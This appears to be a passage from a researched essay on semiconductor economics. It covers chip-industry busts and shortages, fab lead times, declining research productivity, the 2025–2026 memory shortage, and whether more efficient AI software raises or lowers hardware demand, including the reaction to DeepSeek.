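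| 2003 | $166 billion | $22 billion | $30.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 2004 | $213 billion | $37 billion | $34.2 billion | $4.8 billion |

Chip sales fell by 32 per cent in one year and didn't pass their old peak until 2004. Chipmakers cut their capital expenditure by about half between 2000 and 2002. Sales of chipmaking equipment fell by nearly 60 per cent and didn't pass their 2000 level until 2017, before adjusting for inflation.

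Transistor counts, however, kept doubling about every two years, in line with Moore's law. Intel's Pentium 4 processor had 42 million transistors when it appeared in late 2000, and the version released in early 2004 had 125 million.

Price-performance also kept improving. It rose by 48 per cent a year for general processors from 2000 to 2004, according to the official price index that Thompson and Spanuth used. The bust itself may have caused part of that rise, since manufacturers with half-empty fabs had good reason to cut prices. But standard tests of processor speed, which don't depend on prices, show the marked slowdown only after chip sales had recovered, as heat stopped engineers from raising clock speeds.

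Progress continued partly because Intel kept investing. Its revenue fell by 21 per cent in 2001, but it spent almost as much on research as before and raised its capital expenditure from $6.7 billion to $7.3 billion. It was already developing its next manufacturing processes, and AMD would have benefited from any delay. Intel cut its capital expenditure to $3.7 billion by 2003, but by then it had paid for much of the equipment it needed.

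### What a similar fall would do today

If TSMC lost half of its revenue from high-performance computing, its total revenue would fall by 34 per cent, about as much as world chip sales fell in 2001. That would leave it with around $123 billion a year, roughly its revenue in 2025, when it began volume production of its 2-nanometre process. If it kept spending the same amount on operating expenses, which include research, they would rise from about 8 per cent of revenue to about 12 per cent. TSMC could afford to keep developing new processes, though it would also have to pay for all the fabs it has built or started since 2025.

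Other customers would make up for some of the lost sales. If AI data centres bought less memory, memory would get cheaper, and some people who had put off buying a phone or PC would buy one. This would help TSMC, but sales of phone and PC chips couldn't quickly replace the lost AI sales. In 2001, PCs were the main market for leading-edge processors, and that market was much steadier, with shipments falling by less than 5 per cent.

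Competition is also weaker than it was in 2001. If AI spending collapsed, TSMC would have capacity to spare, and Intel might again struggle to find customers for its 14A process. TSMC could then slow its technical progress with less fear of losing its lead, even if it had plenty of money.

Owners of unneeded AI chips would probably rent them out cheaply. Customers would immediately get more computing for their money, but chip designers would sell fewer new chips until demand caught up. Data centres that kept running would need replacement chips within a few years, whereas much of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s stayed usable for decades.

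Growth in installed computing power would slow first, but the total would shrink only if buyers retired more capacity than they replaced. Price-performance and transistors per chip could keep improving, as they did after 2001, because they depend on research that companies started years earlier. Those improvements would be at risk if the slump lasted long enough for companies to cancel new processes and for their suppliers to abandon the machines those processes need.

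### AI as a new source of progress

AI could also strengthen the investment loop. Sales of AI chips already help pay for new fabs and processes. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe another possibility, in which AI does the work that leads to more and better computing.

In one of their feedback loops, AI systems improve the software and training methods behind AI. In another, AI helps design better chips and manufacturing processes, and the better chips run more AI, which does more research. In the third, AI and robots build more fabs and machines, which produce more chips to run more AI. Better chip technology would raise transistor counts or price-performance, while expanding production could raise installed computing power even if the chips never improved.

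Chip research has become much harder, so extra AI labour would have to outpace the growing difficulty. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up with Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over roughly 21 doublings, each one needed about 15 per cent more research effort than the last. If AI did all the research, and each doubling of price-performance doubled the AI labour the industry could afford, research effort would double while the difficulty rose by only 15 per cent. If one doubling took two years, the next would take about 14 months and the one after that 8.

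Those assumptions are very generous, because research also depends on physical experiments. If AI made 40 per cent of the work instantaneous but didn't affect the rest, a two-year doubling would still take 14 months, and extra AI labour couldn't shorten it further. For progress to keep accelerating, AI would also have to speed up the experiments, perhaps by predicting results well enough that engineers could skip most of them.

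Chipmakers also have to pay for equipment. TSMC's operating expenses were about $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12.5 billion. If AI halved them, TSMC would save about $6 billion a year, only a tenth of its capital expenditure. To make fabs much cheaper, AI would have to help suppliers such as ASML build machines more cheaply, and robots would have to take over much of the physical work.

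There are early examples of AI improving chip design. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AI system AlphaEvolve had found unnecessary parts in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google would use the simpler version in an upcoming AI chip. TSMC uses Nvidia software to speed up the calculations behind lithography masks, though most of the gain comes from running them on GPUs rather than from AI doing an engineer's job. The evidence is stronger in software, where Anthropic says its models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. But writing software doesn't require a fab, so this is weak evidence of how quickly AI could improve manufacturing.

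TSMC's plans don't yet show faster progress. Its A14 process is due about three years after its 2-nanometre process, the same gap as between its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre processes, and improves density by only about a fifth. But TSMC started work on A14 before AI could do much of the engineering, so the processes it plans for the 2030s will be a better test of whether AI speeds up progress.

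## Long development times and capacity that arrives late

Chip companies usually wait years for the first useful output from an investment, and how long depends on the type of investment. A new way of making chips can take decades to move from the laboratory to a fab. TSMC now brings a new process generation to volume production about every three years. Building a fab takes two to three years, according to TSMC, and reaching full output takes another one to two.

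Long lead times weaken the investment loop because investors value later income less, and because companies have to guess several years ahead what customers will want. When many companies make the same wrong guess, the industry gets a shortage or a glut.

### From the laboratory to the fab

In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT told a physics meeting that he had focused an image with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. He later recalled that his audience was highly sceptical, according to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, from the optics society SPIE. The finest details in his image were about 4 thousandths of a millimetre wide, coarser than chipmakers could already print with ordinary light. *EUV Lithography* reports that AT&T had printed details eighty times finer by 1990. But the first commercial products that relied on EUV didn't appear until 2019 (VerWey 2024, *Tracing the Emergence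 of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

The light source was one of the hardest problems. Both early experiments used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator much too large to install beside every lithography machine. In the mid-1980s two researchers at Bell Labs tried to make a smaller source by firing a laser at sodium, whereas today's machines use tin as the target.

Moore's law continued before EUV was ready because chipmakers kept shrinking transistors with older machines. When those machines could no longer print fine enough lines, chipmakers turned to multipatterning. A technique that takes 33 years to develop need not delay the industry if other techniques are ready sooner.

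Companies may also wait after a machine goes on sale. High-NA machines became available in 2024, according to Yen's *EUV lithography*, but TSMC doesn't plan to use them until 2030. TSMC's C. C. Wei said the technology would be mature by then and cheap enough for volume production, 张 reports. Wei denied that waiting would put TSMC at a disadvantage.

New processes also make up a small share of sales at first. TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025, but the process accounted for only 3 per cent of the company's sales in the second quarter of 2026 and 8 per cent in the third, according to Focus Taiwan. TSMC expects 2-nanometre output to double in 2027. Its A14 process is due to enter trial production that year and volume production in 2028.

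Chipmakers can sometimes open fabs sooner when customers urgently need chips. TSMC has brought forward production at its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. In October 2026 it also announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, Taiwan. That fab is due to start production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement but too late for customers who need chips now.

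### What waiting costs

Investors value future income by asking how much money they would need today to end up with the same amount. If they require a return of r a year, an income of C that arrives after t years is worth

PV = C / (1 + r)^t

At a required return of 15 per cent, $1 billion is worth $658 million today if it arrives in year three, but $497 million if it arrives in year five. The two-year delay cuts its value by 24 per cent.

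Suppose a $30 billion fab will earn money for five years. If the company pays the full cost now and the income starts within a year, the fab has to bring in $8.9 billion a year, after running costs, to give investors a return of 15 per cent a year. If the income starts two years later, it has to bring in $11.8 billion a year.

Companies can avoid most of that increase because they buy the machines last. If they spend a quarter of the money on the building now and the rest on machines two years later, the fab needs to earn only $9.7 billion a year. Intel used the same flexibility when it left its new building in Arizona empty.

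Research into new techniques is much harder to justify in this way. At 15 per cent a year, $1 billion spent on EUV in 1986 would have had to return about $100 billion in 2019. No investor had to take that risk, because researchers spent modest sums at first and companies invested much more once the technique looked promising. When Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to fund ASML's research in 2012, volume production was seven years away, so each euro had to return only €2.66. The earliest work on a new technique will probably always depend on governments and on companies that can afford long-term research.

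### Why chips swing between shortage and glut

Suppose chipmakers expect demand to grow by 40 per cent a year for three years and build enough fabs to meet it, raising their capacity to 2.74 times its original level. If demand grows by only 10 per cent a year, it reaches 1.33 times its original level, and the fabs run about half empty. In the earlier example of fab costs, even a company with ten fabs lost money when those fabs were less than 70 per cent full.

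If fabs took only one year to build, the same mistake would leave them 79 per cent full, and companies could correct their plans before the next year. The opposite mistake is just as serious. If chipmakers plan for 10 per cent annual growth and demand grows by 40 per cent a year, after three years customers want twice as many chips as the fabs can make.

A shortage raises prices, and several manufacturers respond by building fabs at the same time. The new fabs produce nothing for two or three years, so prices stay high and more companies decide to build. The fabs then open at about the same time and prices fall. Manufacturers keep their fabs running even at prices that don't cover the cost of building them, because that money is already spent and any price above running costs reduces their losses. They don't start building again until demand catches up, which is too late to avoid the next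 shortage.

Prices can swing much more than supply. If the short-run price elasticity of demand is 0.5, a supply 20 per cent below what customers would buy at the old price raises prices by 56 per cent, and a supply 20 per cent above it lowers them by 31 per cent. Buyers make the swings worse by stocking up when they fear a shortage and using up their stocks when it ends.

This pattern is especially clear in memory chips, because one manufacturer's chips can usually replace another's. Flamm measured the prices of DRAM, the memory that computers use while they work. As PC sales surged between 1991 and 1995, prices fell by only 12 per cent a year. They then fell by 64 per cent a year until the end of 1998, or about 95 per cent in three years. Over the whole seven and a half years, they fell by an average of 38 per cent a year, not far from the long-run rate of about 30 per cent. Prices in 1995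 were far above the long-run trend, but by 1998 the glut had pushed them below it.

Total world chip sales fell by at least 8 per cent in 1985, 1996, 1998, 2001, 2009, 2019 and 2023. These falls came two to eleven years apart, which makes the cycle too irregular to plan by. After each fall, sales passed their previous peak within about four years of that peak.

### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

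The current memory shortage followed a glut. Phone and PC sales dropped after the pandemic, leaving memory makers with too much capacity. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, and SK hynix cut its capital expenditure for that year by more than half. Such cuts were reasonable at the time, but they left the industry with fewer new fabs when AI companies began to buy memory in huge quantities.

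AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a kind of DRAM that moves data much faster. Manufacturers make it from the same wafers as ordinary DRAM, and Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that they can sell it for about 30 per cent more. A Samsung executive expects HBM's share of DRAM production to rise from 20 per cent in 2026 to nearly 30 per cent in 2027. Total production would then have to grow by 14 per cent to keep the supply of ordinary DRAM level. Data centres also buy ordinary DRAM for their servers, and altogether they take about 70 per cent of the world's supply.

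Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, although shipments had risen by only about 4 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price was therefore about 4.5 times as high, partly because a larger share of the memory was expensive HBM. If the short-run elasticity of demand were 0.5, a price increase of that size would mean supply covered less than half of what customers would have bought at the old price. If it were 0.25, supply would have covered about 70 per cent. The shortfall may be much smaller than the price increase suggests.

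Some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, and an Xbox costs a third more. Motorola's latest Edge phone has half the storage of the previous one and costs $50 more. A maker of driver-assistance systems paid 40 times its budgeted price for one component. These increases caused the slump in phone and PC sales.

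The largest buyers are paying more as well. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory would take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while their total capital expenditure grew by 50 per cent. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $53 would go on everything else, including processors and buildings. In 2027 that would fall to $48, out of $150. On that forecast, spending on the AI boom would keep growing while spending on everything except memory shrank. Higher memory prices would also worsen price-performance for anyone buying complete systems. Epoch AI's figures would not yet show this because they stop at the end of 2025.

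Memory makers are building again, and Counterpoint Research expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, when new fabs open. This time the makers want customers to share the risk. According to an analyst at Citi, they are seeking binding contracts of up to five years, with customers paying 25 to 30 per cent in advance or even helping to pay for new fabs. Micron has sold at least $150 billion of memory under such contracts, and SK hynix has sold all the DRAM it can make up to the end of 2029.

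These contracts give manufacturers much better information than a forecast. But many of the customers are AI and cloud companies that rely on borrowed money, and a customer that runs out of money can't honour a five-year contract. The prepayments would cover only part of the manufacturer's loss.

Small companies suffer most when large ones reserve supply in advance. W5 Technologies, which makes military communications equipment, was expecting servers but learned that its supplier had redirected them to a "more important order". Han (2026) reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. This is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's finding that makers are shipping more memory, unless Han's sources meant the supply left for customers without long contracts.

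### Whether the shortage is about to end

By December 2026 DRAM prices were still rising, but more slowly. DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter, over four times TSMC's revenue, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Price caps in long-term contracts now cover nearly half of purchases, and phone and PC makers can hardly pay more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives quarterly price forecasts for ordinary DRAM that add up to an increase of 8 to 31 per cent over 2027. At the low end, the whole increase comes in the first half of the year.

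Later in November TrendForce forecast that contract prices would level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. In its pessimistic scenario, server makers cut their orders and use up their stocks, and prices start to fall in late 2027. Digitec's *Trendforce* lists reasons for caution about demand, including electricity shortages, possible restrictions on new American data centres and the chance that Nvidia will lend less to smaller cloud companies.

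The manufacturers disagree. Micron's chief executive said in September that supply would be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, and SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. Digitec points out that these statements came before the latest signs of weakness and covered all memory, including HBM, whereas TrendForce's price forecast covers only ordinary DRAM. Emphasising scarcity also helps the manufacturers negotiate prices. According to Tom's Hardware, Acer's chairman has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer buys a lot of memory and so has the opposite interest.

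Demand for flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, may already be weakening. IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports that some cloud companies have ordered fewer storage drives since the fourth quarter. TrendForce expects flash makers to produce much more in 2027 while demand falls, bringing back oversupply and lower prices. When cloud companies cut their DRAM orders, however, other buyers quickly took the supply they gave up.

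What happens to DRAM depends mostly on how fast demand grows before the new fabs are full. If the market were balanced today and demand grew by 10 per cent a year, a 50 per cent increase in capacity would leave the fabs 81 per cent full in 2028. If demand grew by 40 per cent a year, they could meet only about three-quarters of it. Memory is in short supply today, so some of the new capacity will go to customers who are already waiting. But high prices have also cut demand, and companies that have been hoarding memory may stop buying for a while.

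If DRAM prices fell by 30 per cent a year, their long-run rate of decline, they would take more than four years to return to their level of late 2025. If they fell as fast as they did during the glut of the late 1990s, they would take about a year and a half.

### More researchers for each doubling

Even a perfect forecast of demand wouldn't make research any faster, and each doubling of transistors per chip has taken more research than the last. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

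research productivity = yearly percentage growth in transistors per chip / effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers by dividing the combined research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with university degrees. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at a steady rate. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

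The OECD notes that research money also pays for equipment and materials, so the figure isn't a count of researchers. It also depends on which spending is included. When Bloom and colleagues counted each company's research only in proportion to the share of its patents that were in semiconductors, the increase fell to 8-fold. A broader measure gave 26-fold. For Intel alone the increase was 347-fold, but much of that reflects the company's growth from a tiny size in 1971.

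Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result follows from treating an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, researchers became about 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that after 25 doublings, the next one adds millions of times as many transistors as the first, so it unsurprisingly takes more work.

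This objection matters to the question of whether researchers are running out of ideas, but much less to the investment loop, which depends on each new generation improving on the last by a similar percentage. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that their paper could have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Guzey and colleagues also show how uncertain the factor of 18 is. They start from the narrower estimate of 8 and halve it because companies now do semiconductor research for many products besides processors. They then divide by four in case the most talented engineers have moved to software, and by two in case older companies have become less efficient. The result is 0.5, which would mean that doublings have become easier. They don't believe this, and the last two adjustments are guesses. Dividing by wages should already account for some decline in talent, though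 it will miss part of the decline if good and mediocre engineers earn similar salaries.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, classify this way of measuring research productivity as "naive", suitable only for rough estimates. Progress in chips may depend on research in other fields, and doubling research spending doesn't necessarily buy twice as much useful research. They found that in many fields no available measure of research effort predicts progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. This result reflects the quality of the data more than the nature of research, but it is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure.

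More recently, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked 45 years of patents across American companies and found that companies now get more patents for the same research effort. Both findings could be true of chips, because engineers may produce more inventions per dollar and still need many more inventions for each doubling.

The estimate by Bloom and colleagues ends in 2014, and progress has slowed since. From the H100 to Rubin, the number of transistors per die doubled every 3.7 years instead of every two. At that rate, research productivity would have fallen by nearly half even if companies had kept their research effort at its 2014 level.

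### Can delay end exponential growth?

Suppose every dollar that chipmakers reinvest eventually gives them two dollars to reinvest. If this takes four years, the industry grows by 19 per cent a year. If it takes six years, it grows by 12 per cent, and if it takes eight, by 9 per cent. A longer delay slows growth, but growth remains exponential if the delay stops getting longer.

Investors may refuse to wait, however. Money that doubles in four years earns 19 per cent a year, which is enough for an investor who wants 15 per cent. If doubling takes more than five years, the return falls below 15 per cent and the investor puts the money elsewhere. In this simple example, a small increase in lead times could stop investment altogether.

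Chips would then become scarce, and their prices would rise until investing was worthwhile again, as has happened with memory. This works only if customers are willing to pay the higher prices for more computing. Delay on its own is therefore more likely to make growth slower and less even than to end it. But it makes any fall in demand more dangerous, because companies have already paid for fabs that won't open for years.

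If delays kept lengthening, growth would never stop, but it would no longer be exponential. If companies held their research effort constant and each doubling of transistors per chip needed 15 per cent more work than the last, as an 18-fold increase implies, the doublings would take 2 years, then 2.3, then 2.6. There would be 11 doublings in fifty years instead of 25, and by then transistor counts would be growing by less than 8 per cent a year. With the 8-fold estimate, there would be 13 doublings.

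## Whether more efficient software reduces the demand for hardware

Even when transistors improve slowly, programmers can get more work out of existing ones. This helps users but could reduce chipmakers' sales. Sandberg and Bostrom list more efficient software last among the market changes that could weaken the investment loop, and explain why in a footnote.

New versions of a program, they wrote, tend to need more computing than old ones for the same tasks. This software bloat arises partly because simple code is easier to write than efficient code, and users hardly notice it as long as hardware keeps getting faster. They replace their machines often, because new ones are much better and because old ones struggle with new programs. If hardware progress slowed, programmers would have a reason to write more efficient code, and even people whose programs had never been bloated would gain less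 from a new machine. The cycle of bloat and replacement would then weaken or possibly disappear.

In this account, more efficient software worsens a slowdown in hardware growth, but something else has to start the slowdown.

### Do wasteful programs sell computers?

There is good evidence that improvements in hardware hid a lot of waste in software. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), the computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained that a text editor had once fitted into 8,000 bytes of memory, while newer ones needed a hundred times as much. The essay gave rise to Wirth's law, the claim that software gets slower faster than hardware gets faster. This is true of some simple tasks, though not of computing as a whole. The engineer Dan Luu measured the delay between pressing a key and seeing the letter appear, and found that it was 30 thousandths of a second on an Apple computer from 1983 and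 over 100 thousandths on several machines from the 2010s. Some of that delay comes from screens and keyboards rather than software.

Charles Leiserson, Neil Thompson and colleagues showed in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) how much slower a program can run when it is written for convenience. They multiplied two large tables of numbers with a short program in Python, a popular language that is easy to write, and it took about seven hours. The same calculation in the language C was 47 times as fast. After they also spread the work over all 18 of the processor's cores and adapted the code to the chip's memory and special instructions, it took less than half a second, more than 60,000 times as fast as the Python version. Few programs could be sped up this much, because most already use efficient code for their heaviest calculations.

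Software bloat can shorten a computer's useful life. Suppose a new computer is 2.5 times as fast as its owner's programs require, and those programs need 20 per cent more computing each year. It becomes too slow after five years. If the programs need only 10 per cent more each year, the computer lasts nearly ten years. A manufacturer whose customers replace machines only when they become too slow would then lose almost half its annual sales. The real effect would be smaller, since many computers break or get lost before they become too slow.

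Software can also force people to replace a machine that is fast enough. Windows 11 does not support most processors designed before about 2018, mainly for security reasons, and the end of support for Windows 10 helped raise PC sales in 2025.

It is less clear whether programmers economise when hardware improves more slowly. The minimum memory for Windows rose from 4 megabytes in 1995 to 2 gigabytes for the main version of Windows 7 in 2009, doubling about every year and a half. Windows 10 needed no more in 2015, and Windows 11 needed only twice as much in 2021. The timing is consistent with programmers economising, because general processors were improving more slowly by then. But Microsoft also wanted Windows to run on cheap laptops and tablets. Meanwhile, the median web page grew from under half a megabyte in 2010 to about 2.6 megabytes in 2024, according to the HTTP Archive, which tracks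 a large sample of websites.

Manufacturers now support old devices for longer. Google promised seven years of updates for its new phones in 2023, and Samsung did the same for its best phones in 2024. Not long before, two or three years had been usual. Since June 2025 the European Union has required makers to provide updates for at least five years after they stop selling a model. These changes should lead people to keep their devices even longer. The effect described in the footnote is therefore real for phones and PCs, but it has not so far stopped progress at the leading edge.

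### The rebound effect

The footnote considers only how often people replace their machines. It leaves out the possibility that efficient software makes computing useful for more things, which would increase the demand for hardware.

Suppose programmers find a way to deliver a service, such as translating a page of text, with 1/e of the hardware. If the price of hardware stays the same and hardware is the only cost, competition cuts the price of a translation to 1/e as well. With a constant price elasticity of demand η for translations, customers buy e^η times as many. Each one needs 1/e as much hardware, so the demand for hardware changes by a factor of

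e^η × (1/e) = e^(η − 1)

The table shows what happens when software becomes ten times as efficient.

| η for the service | Use of the service | Demand for hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 |
| 1.0 | × 10 | × 1.00 |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 |

The extra use is called the rebound effect. When η is 0.5, hardware demand falls by 68 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if there were no rebound. When η is above 1, the extra use outweighs the saving.

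The English economist William Stanley Jevons made this argument about coal in the 1860s. As Hull and Sattath explain, better steam engines used less coal for the same work, but they also made factory goods and transport cheaper, and Britain's total coal consumption rose. People often call this the Jevons paradox, but it doesn't always happen. Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy markets find that the rebound in use is too small to cancel the savings.

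More efficient software is less likely to increase hardware demand when hardware is not the only cost of a service, and it rarely is. If hardware makes up half the price and software becomes ten times as efficient, the price falls only to 55 per cent of its old level. Even with η at 1.5, use then rises about 2.5-fold while each unit needs a tenth of the hardware, so hardware demand falls to about a quarter. For hardware demand to rise after a small improvement, η has to exceed 1 divided by hardware's share of the price, which here is 2. A company that uses AI to write software also pays people to check the results, so cheaper AI makes the finished software only slightly cheaper.

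### How much more efficient AI has become

According to Epoch AI, the best existing estimates are that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard falls by a factor of about three each year, but these estimates are very uncertain. One widely used analysis found a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where that gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models, removed or changed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same score. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of less than tenfold, and they estimated that those they hadn't tested multiplied this by less than ten. The total gain for small models was therefore less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a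 year.

Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large models. The biggest improvement was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the much larger models of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Almost 90 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Their largest test models were thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so this extrapolation could be well off.

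If they are right, much of the progress in training doesn't let developers buy less hardware, and methods that work best at large scale give them a reason to buy more. Epoch AI similarly argues that better methods make very large training runs more worthwhile by raising the performance a company can expect from them. Computing budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. A company that only wanted to match its previous model could instead have cut its computing budget by two-thirds each year.

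Running a finished model has become cheaper even faster. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest price per token for a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance typically fell 50-fold a year, though the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task.

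Software accounts for only part of such price falls. Margins change, and chips improved too, though at 49 per cent a year they would account for little more than a doubling over two years. Willison (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80 per cent and that of the larger Terra by 20 per cent, and credited its software improvements. OpenAI said that rewriting low-level code had reduced the cost of serving its model by 20 per cent, and that other experiments had made token generation over 15 per cent more efficient. Together these save about 30 per cent. The rest of Luna's price cut must have come from elsewhere, such as other efficiencies or a lower margin on each token.

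Some savings also have a limit. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that clusters of AI chips achieve 45 to 55 per cent of their theoretical speed, and that this is mostly a problem in training. Running the chips at full speed would therefore only about double their output. Larger gains have to come from methods that need fewer calculations.

### What buyers did with the savings

Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of AI models. During 2025, models of any given quality got much cheaper, but customers mostly used the savings to move to steadily more capable models, so the average price they paid for a million tokens of input stayed near $1. The marketplace handled more than 100 trillion tokens that year.

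Many buyers don't choose the cheapest AI model even when it scores equally well on tests. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost around 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 per cent of tokens on average.

Prices at the top of the market can rise. Google scheduled the prices of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026, according to Willison. At about the same time, the cheapest new models from Anthropic and OpenAI cost $0.10 per million input tokens. Average prices are therefore a poor measure of efficiency, because they depend on which models people choose.

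Businesses are spending more in total. In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, firms reported spending $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then limited spending to $1,500 per employee a month.

### Estimates of η for AI

Demirer and colleagues looked at open models to help separate the effect of price from other causes of growing demand. Several companies run the same open model on their own computers and sell access to it at different prices. The model's quality is the same whoever runs it, so differences in use between companies should largely reflect price, speed and reliability.

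They used 32,539 observations to relate the number of tokens each company sold each day to its price. η was 0.55 when they didn't allow for differences in quality between models, and 1.08 when they compared sellers of the same model. It was 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between sellers and for daily changes in each model's popularity.

As in the studies of cloud computing, these figures are higher than the η for total demand because they include customers switching to a cheaper seller. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically. Demirer and colleagues conclude that η for the whole market is well below their estimates, and so probably below 1 in the short run. They say it may be higher over several years, as firms find new uses.

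Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and got 0.78 or 1.10, depending entirely on the assumed ratio of the potential market to actual sales, a ratio nobody can observe. The newsletter writer whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found a value of almost exactly one. All these estimates use data from a marketplace that, by Nagle and Yue's count, handles just under 1 per cent of the market. Many of its customers are app developers, who probably compare prices more carefully than most buyers.

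A sale on two AI models in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold between 27 July and 14 August, when Terra cost up to 60 per cent less and Luna up to 90 per cent less. Use of a third model, Sol, which stayed at full price, rose by only 11 per cent, so general growth can't explain the jump.

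The discounts imply an η of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna, but these are again elasticities for single products. OpenRouter found that about three-quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from other companies' models. That figure can't show how much of the use was new, because shares always add up to 100 per cent. Total use of rival models rose slightly. The published shares and growth rates imply that total use of the marketplace can have risen by only about a quarter, and some of that would have happened anyway.

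Two other papers give values of η that were not estimated from real markets, so forecasts built on them largely reflect the forecasters' assumptions. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives an η of 1.42, from a simulation in which its model's price fell by half. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes values between 0.2 and 0.7 for its forecasts, on the grounds that computing makes up a small share of the value of AI services. If efficiency rose tenfold, hardware demand would rise 2.6-fold under the simulated value but fall by 50 to 84 per cent under the assumed ones.

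Overall, the evidence suggests that η for AI is around or below 1 in the short run. The long-run value matters more to the investment loop, but nobody has measured it.

### DeepSeek and the share price of Nvidia

In January 2025 investors acted on the belief that efficient software would reduce the demand for chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released its V3 model the month before. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia chips, which were weaker versions of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, or $5.6 million in all. On 20 January it released R1, a model built on V3 that worked through problems step by step. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several tests and cost a small fraction as much to use.

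A week later DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent in a day, erasing about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors reasoned that if good models needed so little computing, AI companies had ordered far too many chips.

The $5.6 million figure was easy to misread because it excluded the cost of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek had said, earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

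V3 was still a real advance. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about a tenth of the computing used for comparable models, and that it performed as well as or better than Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years. V3 appeared only five months after the version of Llama it was compared with. But Meta had chosen a simple design that uses the whole model for every token, while V3 uses only a small part for each one, a method other companies already knew. Epoch AI therefore saw V3 as part of a long trend.

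Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, responded to the worries by citing the Jevons paradox. Spending on hardware did rise. Markmancapitalinsight points out in *The Jevons Paradox* that Meta set its 2025 spending at $60 billion to $65 billion within days of R1's release. The four largest buyers together expect to spend nearly twice as much in 2026 as they forecast for 2025. By July 2025 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion, well above its value before the crash.

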